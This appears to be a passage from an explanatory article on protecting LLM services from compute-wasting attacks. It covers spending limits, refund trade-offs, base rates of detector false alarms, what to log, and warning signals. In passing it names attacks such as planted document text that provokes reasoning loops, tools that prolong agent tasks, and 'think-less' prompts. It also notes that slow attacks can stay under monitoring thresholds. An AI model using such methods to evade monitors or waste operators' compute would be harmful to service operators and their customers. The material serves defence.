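| In money | Costs that token counts miss, such as paid tools | Charges that arrive after the work is done |

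Suppose an operator limits each response from GPT-6.2 Astra to 25,000 tokens, or $1 of output. An agent that makes 50 calls could still spend $50. A task limit of $5 stops it after five full-length responses, and a daily account limit of $20 allows four such tasks. But 500 accounts could together spend $10,000 a day. A daily limit of $5,000 for the whole service would prevent that, although 250 attacking accounts could use it all and shut out everyone else.

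Gu and colleagues measured this trade-off in the system where a small model passes uncertain images to a larger one. Limiting each source and giving priority to logged-in customers protected those customers but couldn't contain a flood from many false identities. Adding a shared limit for everyone cut the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 0.085 seconds, but the larger model then refused 52.1% of legitimate anonymous requests, up from 2.8%.

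Spending limits also have to account for requests that run at the same time. If an account has $2 left and starts 20 requests that could cost $1 each, software that subtracts the cost only after each request finishes may let all 20 through. To prevent this, the software can reserve the maximum cost before each request, refuse the request if the balance is too low, and return any unused money afterward. The drawback is that a customer with 50 cents left can't start a request that could cost $1, even if it would probably cost five cents.

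### What limits cost honest users

A token limit can make a customer pay twice. Suppose a question needs 30,000 output tokens on Astra, which would cost $1.20. With a limit of 25,000, the customer pays $1.00 and may get no answer. A second attempt with a higher limit brings the total to $2.20. An automatic retry at the same limit would probably waste another dollar.

Refunding empty answers would be fairer to these customers, but it would give free compute to an attacker who can reliably cause them. A provider could limit refunds to a few per account each month. Operators who run their own models can do better by ending the reasoning shortly before the limit, which leaves room for an answer. That answer may be wrong, but the customer receives something for the money.

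Reasoning limits affect hard problems most. In OTBench, competition mathematics took more than three times as many reasoning tokens as mathematics of mixed difficulty, so a limit that suits the easier set could cut off much of the harder one. The overall rate of cut-off responses can hide this. If 5% of a service's requests are hard and a limit cuts off 60% of them, those are only 3% of all requests, but the service fails customers with hard problems more than half the time.

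Stopping an agent partway through a task can do more damage than cutting off a single answer, because the agent may leave files half changed or a booking made but not recorded. A task limit should trigger a warning while the agent still has enough budget to save its work and report what is left to do.

Limits can also cause a system under attack to lose work instead of slowing down. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a chain of models protected by batching, limited queues and confidence thresholds. The system could either process 0.006 inputs per second instead of 0.578 or discard 96.7% of its data.

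### Why most alarms may be false

Detecting attacks would spare honest users some of these costs, but a detector that looks accurate in tests can perform poorly on a real service. On its hardest attack, PD3F caught an average of 98% of attacks, and 99% of the requests it flagged were attacks. If the test had equal numbers of attacks and ordinary requests, this implies that it flagged about 1% of ordinary requests. Here is what the same detector would do with 100,000 requests a day:

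| Share of requests that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are attacks |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 in 10 | 9,800 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 980 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but a growing share of its alarms are false because attacks make up less of the traffic. When most alarms are false, the automatic response should be mild, such as a lower place in the queue, and a person should review an account before it is blocked.

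Counting alarms per account helps an operator avoid investigating honest users. If the operator investigates only after 5 alarms in 20 requests, and each honest request has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest account has about a 1 in 730,000 chance of being investigated. But some honest users set off far more false alarms than others. A mathematician whose hard questions set off the alarm 30% of the time has a 76% chance of being investigated. The operator should compare each account with others that do similar work.

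Making a detector more sensitive can greatly reduce accuracy on normal inputs. In the object-tracking system, a cautious setting for the anomaly detector lowered accuracy on normal video by about one point on a 100-point scale, while the most aggressive setting lowered it from 57.2 to 14.7.

### What to log and what should raise an alarm

Useful monitoring doesn't require the reasoning trace, which may contain private data in any case. For each request, an operator should record:

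- the account, type of request, model version and effort level
- new input, cached input, reasoning tokens and answer tokens
- time spent waiting and time spent generating
- why generation ended, such as a normal ending, a token limit or an error
- which documents and tools the model used
- for agents, a task number that links all the calls, with the cost and result of each

*OTora* names three warning signs in agents: abnormal growth in reasoning tokens, repeated tool calls and stalled progress. The table adds others and gives an innocent explanation for each:

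| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent explanation | First check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One account repeatedly gets long traces | Prompts built to waste compute | Hard questions | Compare with similar customers |
| Many accounts get long traces after reading one document | Planted text | A complicated document | Rerun without the document |
| More responses reach the limit with no answer | Text that provokes loops | A limit set too low | Rerun a sample with a higher limit |
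| A task's cost rises without progress | A tool that prolongs the work | A slow outside system | Read the recent tool calls |
| A trace is unusually short | A think-less attack | An easy request or a lower effort level | Rerun at a level where the model always reasons |

Logging the documents matters because an account-level alarm can point to the wrong party. If 40 customers' traces get longer after the model reads the same web page, the operator should remove the page rather than penalize the customers.

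Each combination of request type and effort level should have its own threshold. Flagging the longest 1% of traces in each group is a reasonable start, though it produces 1,000 alarms for every 100,000 requests even when nothing is wrong. It also misses slow attacks. *OTora* warns that these can stay within the normal range for difficult tasks, and that tightening the threshold to catch them raises more false alarms. An account that uses 50% more than similar customers on every request may never set off an alarm for a single request, but its monthly total will stand out.

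The baseline for comparison should stay fixed for a while, because a constantly updated average will rise along with a gradual increase in trace length. Running the same small set of test questions every day helps separate attacks from changes in the model. If traces also become longer on the test questions, the provider has probably changed something.

Unusually short traces need a separate alarm because an attack that makes the model think less saves money and won't appear in any cost report. Many short traces are harmless, so the alarm is most useful just before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment or an email. If 2% of 100,000 daily requests lead to such an action, flagging the 1% of those with the shortest traces would delay 20 actions a day, few enough for a person to check.
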